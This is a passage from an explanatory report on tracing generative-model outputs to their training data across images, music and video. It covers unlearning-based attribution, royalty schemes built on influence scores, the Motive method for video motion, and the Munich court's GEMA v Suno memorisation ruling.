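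*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution to broader groups of training images. The researchers trained a diffusion model on small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and horses, then retrained it ten times, leaving out a different class each time. The retrained models showed which class mattered most to each of 2,048 generated images. The GUDA method makes the trained model forget one class at a time instead of retraining it. It identified the correct class for 72.7% of the images, compared with 66.2% for similarity search and 10% for random guessing.

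They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and tested whether GUDA could identify the most influential of 16 styles. It was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for similarity search and about 6% for guessing. The styles were clearly separate and entered the model through extra training at the end, so they were probably easier to identify than styles scattered through a web-scale dataset.

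Murata and colleagues warn that a group's effect is generally not the sum of its members' effects. For the ten classes, however, one method that combined scores for single pictures was right 71.6% of the time, almost as often as GUDA. Every member of a redundant group can have a small estimated score above zero, so combining the scores can reveal an influence that exact deletions of single pictures miss.

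### From research models to commercial generators

Dai and Gifford consider it practically impossible to attribute images from today's commercial diffusion models to single pictures, people or artists. They already saw attributability decline substantially with tens of thousands of training pictures, and some commercial models train on about a billion. In the 2024 version of their paper, they extended their fitted line to 100 million pictures and predicted a radius too small to see.

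This is a long extrapolation. The largest training set in the study is about 640 times the size of the smallest, but a billion pictures is about 6,000 times the size of the largest. The extra pictures may also differ in kind. Adding faces to a collection of faces makes the existing ones more redundant, while a web-scale collection also gains new subjects as it grows. A billion pictures might include only three of one village church, and a generated image of that church could depend heavily on each of them.

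Large models also reproduce some training pictures almost exactly. Dai and Gifford cite a rate of about one in a million generated images for models trained on about a billion pictures. They say individual outputs can therefore be attributable even when the average radius is tiny.

Memorisation can also occur when the radius is small. If a training set contains 100 copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it, deleting one copy will probably not change the output, so the radius would be small even though the output is plainly a copy. To detect such cases, an investigator would have to group all the copies into one unit before training the ensemble.

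The experiments covered only images, and MIT says it is still an open question whether language model outputs become unattributable in the same way. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* examines a related standard for models that generate one token at a time and finds obstacles to two natural ways of meeting it. However, that paper concerns credit for documents a model consults while answering, not for its training data.

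### Copyright and privacy

Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay could help developers defend against copyright claims. A copyright owner usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work. They argue that if a model would have produced the same image without that work, this appears to refute access, provided the developer collected enough data. In his interview with Yavuz, Dai acknowledges the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

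To support this argument, they cite an article about clean-room procedures, in which programmers who have never seen a rival's code write their own version. Even if the two versions are similar, the programmers can't have copied. An ensemble with some components switched off resembles those programmers, but the complete ensemble that made the original image did train on the work. The remaining components may also have trained on other copies of it, which no proper clean room would allow. The experiment can therefore show that one file was unnecessary, but not that the developer lacked access to the work.

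Failing to trace an output to a work also does not settle whether the developer was allowed to train on that work. Yavuz, an artist, notes that a company could still be liable for the training itself.

Developers can use the ensemble to select images that are hard to attribute, by generating images repeatedly and keeping only those with a radius below some limit. Gifford told MIT that companies should adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs do not derive from particular people or works. Kaptur objects that this presents untraceable outputs as a form of compliance with the law. The filter could also let through a copy of any photograph that appears many times in the training data under different units.

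Single deletions suit questions of privacy better, because a person may reasonably ask whether her own photographs affected a generated face. Dai and Gifford found that generated faces are often independent of any one person in the training set, which they describe as a natural form of privacy protection. This protection is not guaranteed, since a model may still memorise a particular face. The test also misses photographs of a person that the dataset lists under another name.

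James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious in MIT's article. With reliable attribution, a court could tell whether an output resembles a protected work because of copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, and to expect that courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying.

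## Music: influence scores and the payment of royalties

Several music companies want to pay artists according to how much their work influenced a generated song. Dividing royalties this way may require more accurate influence scores than an engineer needs to find the relevant part of a dataset.

### The layers of a song

A song with vocals has at least four layers: the lyrics, the composition (its melody and harmony), the recorded performance and the singer's voice. A songwriter or publisher usually controls the composition, and a performer or record label usually controls the recording. A band that records a cover makes a new recording of someone else's composition. Lawsuits can concern a single layer. For example, SOCAN, which collects licence fees for songwriters, composers and publishers in Canada, sued the AI music company Suno in September 2026 over performing rights in musical works,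 as Gheciu (2026) reports in *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators*.

Suppose the ferry owner writes some lyrics and asks a music generator to set them. The melody might come mostly from old folk dances that nobody owns, and the harmony from a living songwriter. The accordion sound might come from a session player whose label owns the recordings, and the voice from a singer who wrote none of the songs she recorded. A method that gives each training track a single score can't divide money among these people, because each track combines melody, harmony, instruments and voice.

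### Unlearning a generated song

*Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) adapts Wang and colleagues' 2024 unlearning method to music. The method ranks training tracks by how much the model's error on them rises after it is made to unlearn a generated song. The researchers, who work at Sony, trained a text-to-music diffusion model on a private catalogue of 115,000 tracks, or 4,356 hours.

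The model works on two minutes of audio at a time, so the software pads shorter tracks with silence. When Choi and colleagues unlearned short tracks without allowing for this, the model unlearned silence as well as music. They fixed this by ignoring the padding during unlearning. They also had to change all of the model's main layers, because changing only a small part of them, which had worked for pictures, gave much worse results.

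To check the method, they picked 40 varied tracks from the training set and unlearned each one as if the model had just generated it. If the method works, the track itself should rank first among the 115,000. Its average rank was 6,616 with the silence included and 1 with the final settings. The 100 highest-ranked tracks also sounded more like the unlearned track than the 100 lowest-ranked, with average similarities of 0.66 and 0.26 measured with CLAP, an embedding model for sound and text.

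This test is easy, and a similarity search would also pass it, because a recording is most similar to itself. Choi and colleagues also used the same 40 tracks to choose the method's settings, and they did not retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks to confirm that those tracks mattered. The test therefore shows that the method can find an exact copy, but not that it can measure what influenced a new song. Serrà and colleagues' later tests on pictures give another reason for caution, because the unlearning method that Choi and colleagues adapted did barely better than chance in them.

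Choi and colleagues then generated 16 two-minute tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. A correlation of 1 would mean two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

| Method | What it compares | Correlation with unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | The generator's internal activity on the two tracks | 0.56 |
| CLAP | Embeddings of the sound | 0.46 |
| CLEWS | Embeddings trained to recognise versions of the same piece | 0.32 |
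| RPS | The generator's last layer, weighted by its training errors | 0.11 |

With a correlation of 0.46, CLAP's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the unlearning scores. The unlearning scores also fell steeply after the first few tracks, while the similarity scores fell more gradually, so royalties paid in proportion to the unlearning scores could go to fewer artists. LPIPS and RPS both use the generator's internals but disagree with each other, so access to the model does not guarantee a single answer.

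The method is also expensive. Unlearning one song took about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, and measuring the error on the whole catalogue took about five hours on eight of them. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, attributing one song would cost about $80.

### When the same tracks score highly for every song

As with pictures, an attribution method for music may name nearly the same tracks whatever the output is. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, devised a way to detect this without retraining. They take the list of scores that a method gives to the training data for each song, and calculate how closely the lists for different songs agree:

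κ = average of |correlation between the scores for song *j* and song *k*|, over all pairs of songs

If κ is close to 1, the method's results barely depend on the song. Han, Panahi and Tatar first tried this on a model that generates piano music as notes. Other researchers had already used retraining to measure the accuracy of four attribution methods on that model. The most accurate method, TRAK, had the lowest κ at 0.022, and the least accurate had the highest at 0.129. Han et al. write that all four of their reliability measures rank the methods in the same order as retraining did, but in their table of results only κ and one other do. Four methods are also too few to show that κ predicts accuracy in general.

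The results varied widely for a model that generates audio in three stages, from broad structure to fine detail. For the middle stage, one method that compares gradients had a κ of 0.997 and TRAK had 0.991, so each produced almost the same ranking for all 7,148 songs. For the first stage, a newer method called FactGraSS had a κ of 0.012. Similarity searches were also affected, and the one based on CLAP had a κ of 0.58.

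κ can rule out a method for paying royalties, but a low κ does not prove that the method works, since random numbers would also give unrelated lists.

ARIA also tests whether the highest-ranked tracks are unusually alike in rhythm, harmony or timbre (the character of a sound, such as an accordion's reediness). The middle-stage method with a κ of 0.997 had been returning one fixed group of similar tracks. The timbre similarity of its highest-ranked tracks was 29.6 standard deviations above that of a random group, but 7.6 below after the researchers subtracted the pattern common to all songs. For audio, ARIA leaves out melody because software can't yet extract it reliably from a full recording. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to pay composers and performers separately, because a songwriter's claim often depends on melody.

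### Functional dependency

A track that scores highly for every song might still deserve payment, because the whole model may depend on it. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), Han, Liu and colleagues use "functional dependency" for the ways a model or its output depends on training data, whether or not the two sound alike. They split each score into three parts:

score = global + group + specific

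The global part of a track's score is its average over all generated songs. The group part is the track's average over a cluster of songs with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is whatever remains for one song. For example, a track might score 5 and 3 for two songs in one group, and 1 and −1 for two in another. Its global part is 2, the average of all four scores. The first group averages 4, so its group part is 4 − 2 = 2. The score of 5 is therefore 2 + 2 + 1, where the final 1 is the specific part.

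Han and colleagues applied this to four models that generate music token by token. They trained the models further on 30,000 ten-second segments, generated 480 pieces with each model, and scored the segments with several methods. The table gives the range across the four models for some of these methods, as a share of the variation in scores.

| Method | Global part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, which adds up gradient products during training | 14–65% | 13–24% |
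| GradDot, which multiplies gradients at the end of training | 11–40% | 11–21% |
| LoGra, an influence-function method | 6–13% | 7–10% |
| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% |
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 2% |

Han and colleagues also tested whether the parts correspond to real effects. For GradDot and TRAK, they removed the tenth of the segments that scored highest on one part, retrained the model and compared it with a model retrained without a random tenth. On average, the affected music became less probable in every case, though by no more than about 2.3% per token. The global part is therefore partly a real dependency and not just an error in the scores. They compare it to a general payment for training, which would not depend on any particular output.

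The groups matched neither genre nor simple features of the sound. Two pieces in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. This supports the idea that influence differs from resemblance, although Han and colleagues couldn't say what the groups represent. When they used genre to define the groups instead, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores changed under GradDot and TracIn, and 20% to 36% changed under LoGra, FactGraSS and TRAK. If a company paid only for the specific part, its definition of a group would therefore affect who was paid.

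### What Sureel AI and Musical AI disclose

Warner Music Group announced on 10 June 2026 that it had agreed to buy the attribution company Sureel AI. Warner claims that Sureel creates "AI DNA" for each work by breaking it into parts, then traces how AI models use those parts. It also says Sureel tracks the use of artists' voices and likenesses and has millions of music assets in its registry. In the announcement, Warner does not explain how the software calculates a contribution, give an error rate or cite an independent test.

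*華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that Warner Music and Sureel did not disclose the price of the acquisition. Citing *Billboard*, it adds that some researchers doubt whether anyone can measure one work's contribution to a model trained on tens of millions of works. The report also says that Sureel has long argued for independent third-party attribution. Warner says that Sureel will remain a standalone platform, but Warner will now own it and would benefit from higher scores for its own catalogue.

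SOCAN named the Canadian company Musical AI an approved technology partner in July 2026. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) reports that the two organisations will explore tools for consent, attribution and reporting, but that the agreement does not create a royalty system. Musical AI reportedly analyses a generated song to identify the licensed works that influenced it, and assesses compositions and recordings separately. Hypebot gives no test results and does not say whether the software uses the generator's parameters. If the software examines only the finished song, then by the counterfactual standard it measures resemblance rather than influence.

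An independent auditor could follow the removal tests on pictures by training a generator with and without certain catalogues and checking whether the company's scores predict the differences. To test the separate scores for compositions, the auditor could add new recordings of a known piece to the training set and check whether the composer's score rises while the original performer's does not.

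Some licensing deals already depend on attribution. In July 2026, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution, which serves independent artists and labels, announced a partnership that lets Symphonic's clients opt in to revenue from AI. The partnership will use Sureel's technology to track compositions, lyrics and recordings in generated content. Many Creative Commons licences require a different kind of attribution, in which anyone who shares a recording must name its author without having to estimate the recording's influence.

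### One royalty pool under three rules

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a small music generator is trained on 1,000 tracks from three rights holders: a folk-dance archive with 800 tracks, an accordionist with 150 and a shanty choir with 50. Its operator has $10,000 in royalties to distribute for one month. Many of the songs the generator produced that month sound like sea shanties, but their rhythms depend heavily on the folk dances.

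The first rule gives every track an equal share, or $10. The second divides the money in proportion to influence score. The average score per track is 0.01 for the archive, 0.04 for the accordionist and 0.12 for the choir, so their totals are 8, 6 and 6. The third divides the money by similarity to the generated songs, and a similarity search gives the archive 20%, the accordionist 20% and the choir 60%. The last column shows the effect of a small fault in the influence method that adds 0.01 to every track's score.

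| Rights holder | Equal shares | By influence | By similarity | By influence, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk-dance archive | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $5,333 |
| Accordionist | $1,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Shanty choir | $500 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $2,167 |

The choir receives twelve times as much under the similarity rule as under equal shares. The error moves $1,333 to the archive, most of it from the choir, without changing the order of any two tracks. Because the error recurs with every track, one too small to notice in a single score adds up to a large sum for a large catalogue. A test that checks only rankings, such as the linear datamodeling score, would not detect an error that affected every track equally.

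### Are the scores accurate enough?

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far actual influence scores are from what paying royalties would require. They fine-tuned an open audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. For 200 generated pieces, they compared the change caused by removing each catalogue with the estimates from two influence-function methods, D-TRAK and EKFAC.

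They define how informative the scores for a catalogue are as:

informativeness = covariance(score, true contribution) / variance(score)

This is 1 when differences in the scores match differences in the true contribution, and 0 when the scores contain no information about it. Their proposed royalty rate divides informativeness by the artist's aversion to risk:

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

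The artist receives a share of the revenue attributed to the catalogue, set by a royalty rate between 0 and 1, and a fixed fee covers the rest of the payment. For the median artist, the signal in the scores was about a twentieth of the noise, which gives an informativeness of 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate would be 2.4%, and the fixed fee would make up almost all of the payment.

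At that level of risk aversion, none of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough to make royalties the better choice. At a level of 1 or below, only a collection of 31 classical tracks did, when scored by D-TRAK. EKFAC gave the same collection scores of the opposite sign. EKFAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose for 6 of the 22 catalogues, and D-TRAK's did so for 3.

The two methods ranked the catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. If a contract paid a set amount per point, changing the method could multiply an artist's royalties by a thousand. Dividing a fixed pool of money in proportion to the scores would fully correct for this only if the difference in scale were the same for every catalogue, but it varied. In a pilot study with 100 artists and a model that generates notes rather than audio, no catalogue qualified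 for royalties.

These results depend partly on the assumption that someone wants payment to follow contribution. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company that wants only profit always offers a fixed fee instead of royalties. The measured "true" contribution may also contain noise, since training a model twice on the same music gives slightly different results. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25 to 40 times to achieve half the benefit of perfect attribution.

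### Paying by influence or by catalogue

The argument for paying by influence is that artists do not contribute equally. Equal shares reward the archive in the example for its size, and would encourage it to split long recordings into short ones. A fixed fee does not rise if the generator becomes a commercial success. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform terms are most likely to drive away artists with distinctive styles, because they tend to have better alternatives, and that the company can't replace these artists by using more of everyone else's music.

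Under payment by catalogue, a company licenses an artist's or label's whole collection for an agreed fee. The two sides can negotiate a higher fee for a distinctive collection, so the amount need not depend on the number of tracks. Artists know what they will receive, and nobody has to spend hours of computing time on each song. Payment by catalogue also avoids the problem of attribution decay. If music behaves like the pictures in the MIT experiment, removing one artist from a very large training set may change a song too little for any method to measure, and royalties based on influence scores would then reflect random error.

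With present methods, the case for fixed fees is stronger. Influence scores could still inform the negotiation, especially if the company averaged them over many songs and several methods, but a company that relied on them would need outside supervision. Zhang and colleagues show that artists who could alter their reported scores would gain by making them look steadier than they are, even without raising the average. They also show that no contract that pays in proportion to the scores can prevent this, and they recommend that an auditor, collection society or regulator oversee the calculation.

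All of these schemes also require a list of the music in the training set. Only a minority of music generators come with documentation of the sources and licences of their training data, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

### Recording the inputs instead

A generator can avoid some of the guesswork in attribution by building each song from recordings the user selects. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, MixAudio, in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*. It was made by the South Korean company where most of them work. Instead of writing a text prompt, the user supplies a short recording for each instrument, which the new part imitates, and can add a backing track for the part to fit. MixAudio logs every recording it uses.

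A log can show that MixAudio received a recording, but not that the recording affected the music. Kim and colleagues tested for this effect by replacing one input at a time. When they replaced the recording MixAudio was meant to imitate, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89. For comparison, unrelated clips score 0.66 and matched clips 0.92. When they replaced the backing track, the harmony followed the new track and the timbre hardly changed. They therefore credit imitated recordings to the owners of recordings, and backing tracks to the owners of compositions. They say this division is based on how the model behaves, not on copyright law.

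The log would not include a song that MixAudio had memorised in training. To find such cases, the team searched the training set for close matches to 994 generated parts. Their software flagged 59 parts, and listeners judged one of them to be a substantial copy of a work whose owner was not listed in the log. The software may have missed other copies.

The company tested its own product, and the results apply only to songs made from chosen recordings. The results also don't cover most of what the model learned. If a user supplies ten seconds of accordion, the log will credit that player, but not the musicians from whose recordings MixAudio learned how an accordion part fits a waltz. MixAudio's developers licensed that training music, so those musicians' pay depends on the licence.

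## Video: tracing movement to training clips

A single influence score for a song can't separate the melody from the singer's voice. Video has a similar problem, because a generated clip's look and movement can come from different training examples. For the ferry in the owner's advertisement, the model might have learned the look of the paint from photographs of ferries and the slow roll on the swell from a clip of a floating crate.

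In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) present Motive, a method meant to rank training clips by their influence on how things move in a chosen video, called the query. They designed it for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of clips.

### Why methods for pictures fall short

A method based on influence functions will run on video, but backgrounds can dominate its scores. Sky, water and walls often fill most of the frame and hardly change. Two clips filmed in the same harbour may therefore score as similar even if a ferry crosses one and a crane turns in the other.

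Clip length also distorts the scores, because longer clips tend to produce larger gradients. Before Wu and colleagues gave all clips the same number of frames, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with clip length. For a query that showed something floating, the top clips had no obvious theme before the correction, but afterward they showed waves, surfers and floating objects.

Longer videos also take more computation. One gradient for about five seconds of video took 54 seconds on a data-centre chip, so averaging over ten noise levels, as a careful method for images might, would take nine minutes per clip.

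### How Motive scores a clip

Motive starts with AllTracker, a program that follows each pixel from frame to frame. It turns the distances into weights between 0 and 1:

weight = (M − M_min) / (M_max − M_min)

M is the distance a pixel moves between two frames, and M_min and M_max are the smallest and largest distances in the clip. If M_min is 0 and M_max is 20, a pixel with an M of 5 gets a weight of 0.25.

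The video model works on a compressed clip in which each position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so Motive shrinks the map of weights to match. It then adds noise to the clip, measures the model's error at each position and multiplies that error by the weight:

motion loss = average of (weight × squared error)

The gradient of this loss therefore depends mainly on the moving parts of the clip. For the smallest model that Wu and colleagues tested, the gradient has 1.4 billion entries. Motive divides it by the number of frames and, much as TRAK does, compresses it to 512 numbers with a random projection. It then scores the clip by the cosine similarity between this compressed gradient and the query's.

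Dividing a gradient by the number of frames cannot change the score, because cosine similarity ignores the gradient's size. Wu and colleagues reduce the length bias in an earlier step, by converting every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames a second. This lowered the correlation with length by 54%, so some of the bias remained.

### Two harbour clips and a bath

Suppose a model has only four parameters, which control harbours, bathrooms, gliding and turning, in that order. The query shows a ferry gliding across a harbour. Its gradient is (10, 0, 2, 0). The first number is large because the harbour fills most of the frame. The camera shakes slightly, so Motive gives the background a weight of 0.05 and the ferry 1. This changes the query's gradient to (0.5, 0, 2, 0), and Motive adjusts the training clips' gradients in the same way.

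| Training clip | Gradient before weighting | Score without weights | Score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ferry gliding across the same harbour | (10, 0, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A crane turning in the same harbour | (10, 0, 0, 2) | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| A toy boat gliding across a bath | (0, 10, 2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Without the weights, the crane clip matches the query almost as well as the other ferry clip does. Adding the weights lowers the crane clip's score nearly to zero and raises the toy boat clip's to 0.94.

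Real models don't have separate parameters for scenery and movement. Motive separates moving regions from still ones, but this only partly separates movement from appearance. Within a moving region, the gradient still depends on what the object looks like, so a training clip with a red hull could score higher for a video of a red ferry, even if the two boats take different courses. Motive's motion weights also record only where things move and how far, not their direction or path.

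In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared movement more directly. They computed the direction each pixel moves in and looked for three consecutive steps that match between a generated video and a training clip. To test the measure, people labelled 1,000 generated videos. The measure ranked a copied movement above an uncopied one 76% of the time, and 97% of the time once the software ignored still frames and simple camera pans. Like other similarity searches, it can find a training clip that resembles the generated video but can't show that the clip influenced it.

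Chen and colleagues also found that video models had memorised still pictures, because developers often build these models from image generators. An investigator who searches only the training clips would miss those pictures.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen clips

Wu and colleagues tested Motive on two models from the open Wan family, with 1.3 and 5 billion parameters, and on an LTX-Video model with about 2 billion. They took samples of 10,000 clips from two public collections, VIDGEN-1M and 4DNeX-10M. Their 50 queries covered ten kinds of movement, such as rolling, bouncing and floating.

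Each training clip got a vote from every query for which it scored above a cutoff. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 10% of clips with the most votes, then generated videos from new prompts for the same ten movements. They scored the videos with VBench, a set of automatic tests. The table shows VBench's "dynamic degree", the percentage of videos with substantial movement.

| Clips used for fine-tuning | Wan2.1, 1.3 billion | Wan2.2, 5 billion | LTX-Video |
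|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 39.6 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| All | 42.0 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| A random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| The 10% with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| 10% chosen with V-JEPA, a video embedding | 41.6 | 45.6 | 40.2 |
| 10% chosen by Motive without its weights | 43.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| 10% chosen by Motive | 47.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

Motive did best on all three models. The top tenth of clips by influence contained only 4.3% more movement on average than the bottom tenth, so Motive was not simply choosing the clips with the most movement. The lowest-ranked clips included static footage, shots in which only the camera moved, and cartoons.

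A higher dynamic degree does not necessarily mean better movement, though, since a ball that bounces too high would also count towards it. VBench's score for smooth motion barely changed on the Wan models, staying at 96.3 on the smaller one and rising from 97.5 to 97.6 on the larger one, but it rose from 94.6 to 95.5 on LTX-Video.

Human judgements help here because people can see whether a movement looks right. Seventeen people compared pairs of videos for 50 prompts and chose the video with better motion in each pair.

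| Motive compared with | Preferred Motive | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.1% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random 10% | 58.9% | 12.1% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning on all the clips | 53.1% | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| Motive without its weights | 46.9% | 20.0% | 33.1% |

The 74.1% reflects the benefits of both fine-tuning and choosing the clips well. The comparison with a random tenth of the clips isolates the benefit of the choice, and Motive still won about twice as often as it lost. Its lead over the version without motion weights was smaller, so the evidence for the weights is weaker than the evidence for choosing clips by influence.

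In *MOTIVE*, their conference slides, Paschalidou, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a carefully chosen 10% of the data can match or exceed the full dataset, especially on motion. The results support this for the ten movements tested, though fine-tuning on all the clips still scored up to 0.7 points higher on some VBench measures of consistency and image quality. The chosen clips also had an advantage because Wu and colleagues selected them for the same movements they later tested.

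### Useful clips and actual sources

These experiments show that Motive can pick out training clips that improve the movement in a model's videos, but not that a particular generated video got its movement from a particular clip.

Wu and colleagues made all 50 query videos with Google's Veo 3 to get clean examples of each movement. Veo 3 was not one of the models they studied, and they did not have its training data, so Motive's scores cannot show which clips Veo learned from. When Motive ranks a surfing clip highly for a Veo video of a floating cube, the score estimates how much the clip would help a Wan model produce such a video.

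For a video from a fine-tuned Wan model, Motive would score only the fine-tuning clips, even though the model had already learned much about movement in its original training. A removal test on the fine-tuning clips could check a claim about a video's source, but Wu and colleagues did not run one. They also leave using a model's own videos as queries to future work.

The ranking of a single clip may also be unreliable. To save time, Motive computes each gradient at one noise level, with the same random noise for every clip. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with one based on ten noise levels. Compressing the gradients to 512 numbers also changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the one from the full gradients.

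Ten noise levels may be too few for a reliable reference. In *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated Motive's calculation on 11 clips, using each in turn as the query and ranking the other ten. Rankings based on 16 randomly chosen noise levels had a correlation of only 0.25 with those based on 768 levels, and using 256 random levels raised it to 0.81. Spreading the levels evenly over the range increased these figures to 0.41 and 0.92. The sample was very small, and they did not check whether the better rankings led to better fine-tuning.

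Motive can choose good data despite such errors because it pools votes from 50 queries to select about a thousand clips, so a few wrong choices would do little harm. But a single wrong choice would invalidate a claim that one clip was the source of one movement.

The voting also favours clips that help with many movements. On average, 24% of the most influential clips for one kind of movement were also among the most influential for another. For bouncing and floating, the overlap was about 45%. The pattern was similar in both collections. Wu and colleagues attribute the overlap to physical similarities between the movements. But a work may rank highly for many outputs because of the scoring method, as Kim and colleagues note about music.

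Motive treats each clip as a single unit, which causes some errors. If a boat rolls for one second and lies still for the next four, the still part dilutes the clip's score. Motive also doesn't account for guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's effect while the model generates a video, so it may miss how guidance changes the movement.

Scoring 10,000 clips took about 150 hours on one chip. Each additional query takes less than a minute, because Motive stores the compressed gradients. At the speed of that first run, scoring a million clips would take one chip about 21 months. A developer could divide the work among many chips, but would still need the training clips and the model's parameters.

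### Sound and picture together

Motive covers only the pictures. As of December 2026, no published method appears to trace a generated video's picture and soundtrack jointly to training data, though a company could have a private tool. Wu and colleagues mention video with audio only as a direction for future research.

The word "attribution" can be misleading here. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) uses it to mean identifying the model that made a video, while *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) uses it to mean matching a sound to the visible object that should be making it.

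Some methods cover part of the problem. *DualMark* (2025) describes a way to identify both the model that generated a recording and the dataset used to train that model, but only for sound. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) ranks training examples for models that read images and text. Removing the image from a test question nearly reversed the ranking, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.80. If video models behave similarly, muting the ferry advertisement could change which training clips it is traced to.

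When one model generates both the pictures and the sound of a video, an investigator can't safely trace them separately. *LTX-2* (2026), which describes such a model, notes that speech largely determines how lips move and that the visible surroundings determine how a sound echoes. Training data in one medium can also affect output in another. *CrossEdit* (2026) reports adding audio-only examples to the training data of a system that edits videos with sound. Human ratings of how well the system preserved the pictures improved, and its overall score rose from 0.26 to 0.35, but the added data worsened results on edits that required precise timing between sound and picture.

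Motive's approach suggests how a joint method might work. Suppose a model's training error is the sum of a picture error and a sound error. Each gradient then has a picture part, p, and a sound part, s, and the product of the query's gradient and a training clip's gradient has four terms:

g_query · g_clip = p_query · p_clip + s_query · s_clip + p_query · s_clip + s_query · p_clip

The first two terms compare picture with picture and sound with sound. The third estimates how the training clip's soundtrack affected the generated picture, and the fourth estimates how the clip's picture affected the generated sound. Separate tools for video and audio would miss the last two.

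Nobody appears to have tested such a calculation. An investigator would have to decide how to scale the picture and sound parts, since either could dominate the total. Training a model on several tasks could also complicate the scores, because the same clip could have a different gradient for each task. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to generate sound and picture together 60% of the time, picture from sound 15% of the time and sound from picture another 15%. To check the scores, a developer could retrain the model without some clips' soundtracks while keeping their pictures, and then do the reverse.

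## GEMA v Suno: how a court linked outputs to training songs

Research methods for pictures, music and video estimate how much a training item influenced an output. A court sometimes does not need such an estimate, if the output is recognisably a work that the developer admits using for training. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, took this approach in its lawsuit against Suno, an American company whose software turns text prompts into finished songs.

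On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour in case 42 O 763/25. It found that Suno's models had memorised six songs, meaning they had retained enough of each to reproduce it recognisably. The case concerned only the compositions, not the lyrics or the recordings.

### The songs and the prompts

Suno did not dispute that it had trained versions 3.5 and 4 of its generator on the six songs, according to the published judgment, LG München I (2026). Its training data contained millions of complete recordings. Suno took the six songs from YouTube by "stream ripping", or saving audio that the site offers only for playback. To do this, it bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a protection that hides each audio file's address with a frequently changing algorithm. Suno then combined each recording with its title, genre and lyrics for training,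 so its models could learn which music goes with which words.

GEMA's staff and lawyers tested the generator by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times and gave the court the output that showed the resemblance most clearly.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered | The output compared with the original |
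|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly the same refrain melody, no introduction |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 124 | A counterpart for every note of the verse, simpler synthesizer riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | Same exchange between verse and refrain, simpler bass, different strings |
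| "Forever Young" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 12 | One small difference in the verse melody, beat twice as fast |
| "Rasputin" | Late 70s disco | 8 | Same rhythm, partly different refrain melody, much of the accompaniment missing |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Latino pop | 4 | Nearly the same melody, altered bass line |

The judges listened to all the songs and outputs at a hearing in March 2026 and compared them in musical notation. They considered themselves average listeners, so they refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the songs were recognisable.

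"Rasputin" was a harder case because part of its verse closely resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim". A model could have learned that part from recordings of the folk song. The court relied instead on the verse combined with a refrain that the folk song lacks. The output had both, but the melody of its refrain matched only in part, so the evidence is weaker than for "Big in Japan".

### From the outputs to the model

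Copyright owners rarely see anyone copy their work. Courts therefore often infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and a similarity too close to be a coincidence. Suno had admitted access, so Dai and Gifford's argument that untraceable outputs could undercut proof of access did not arise. But GEMA wanted to prove that the model itself contained copies, which required a further inference. LG München I reasoned as follows:

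1. Suno had trained its models on the six songs.
2. GEMA's prompts contained the words of the songs but not the music.
3. The outputs matched the music over long and complex passages, which ruled out chance.
4. The models' parameters must therefore have retained at least part of each song's content, and not only general patterns.

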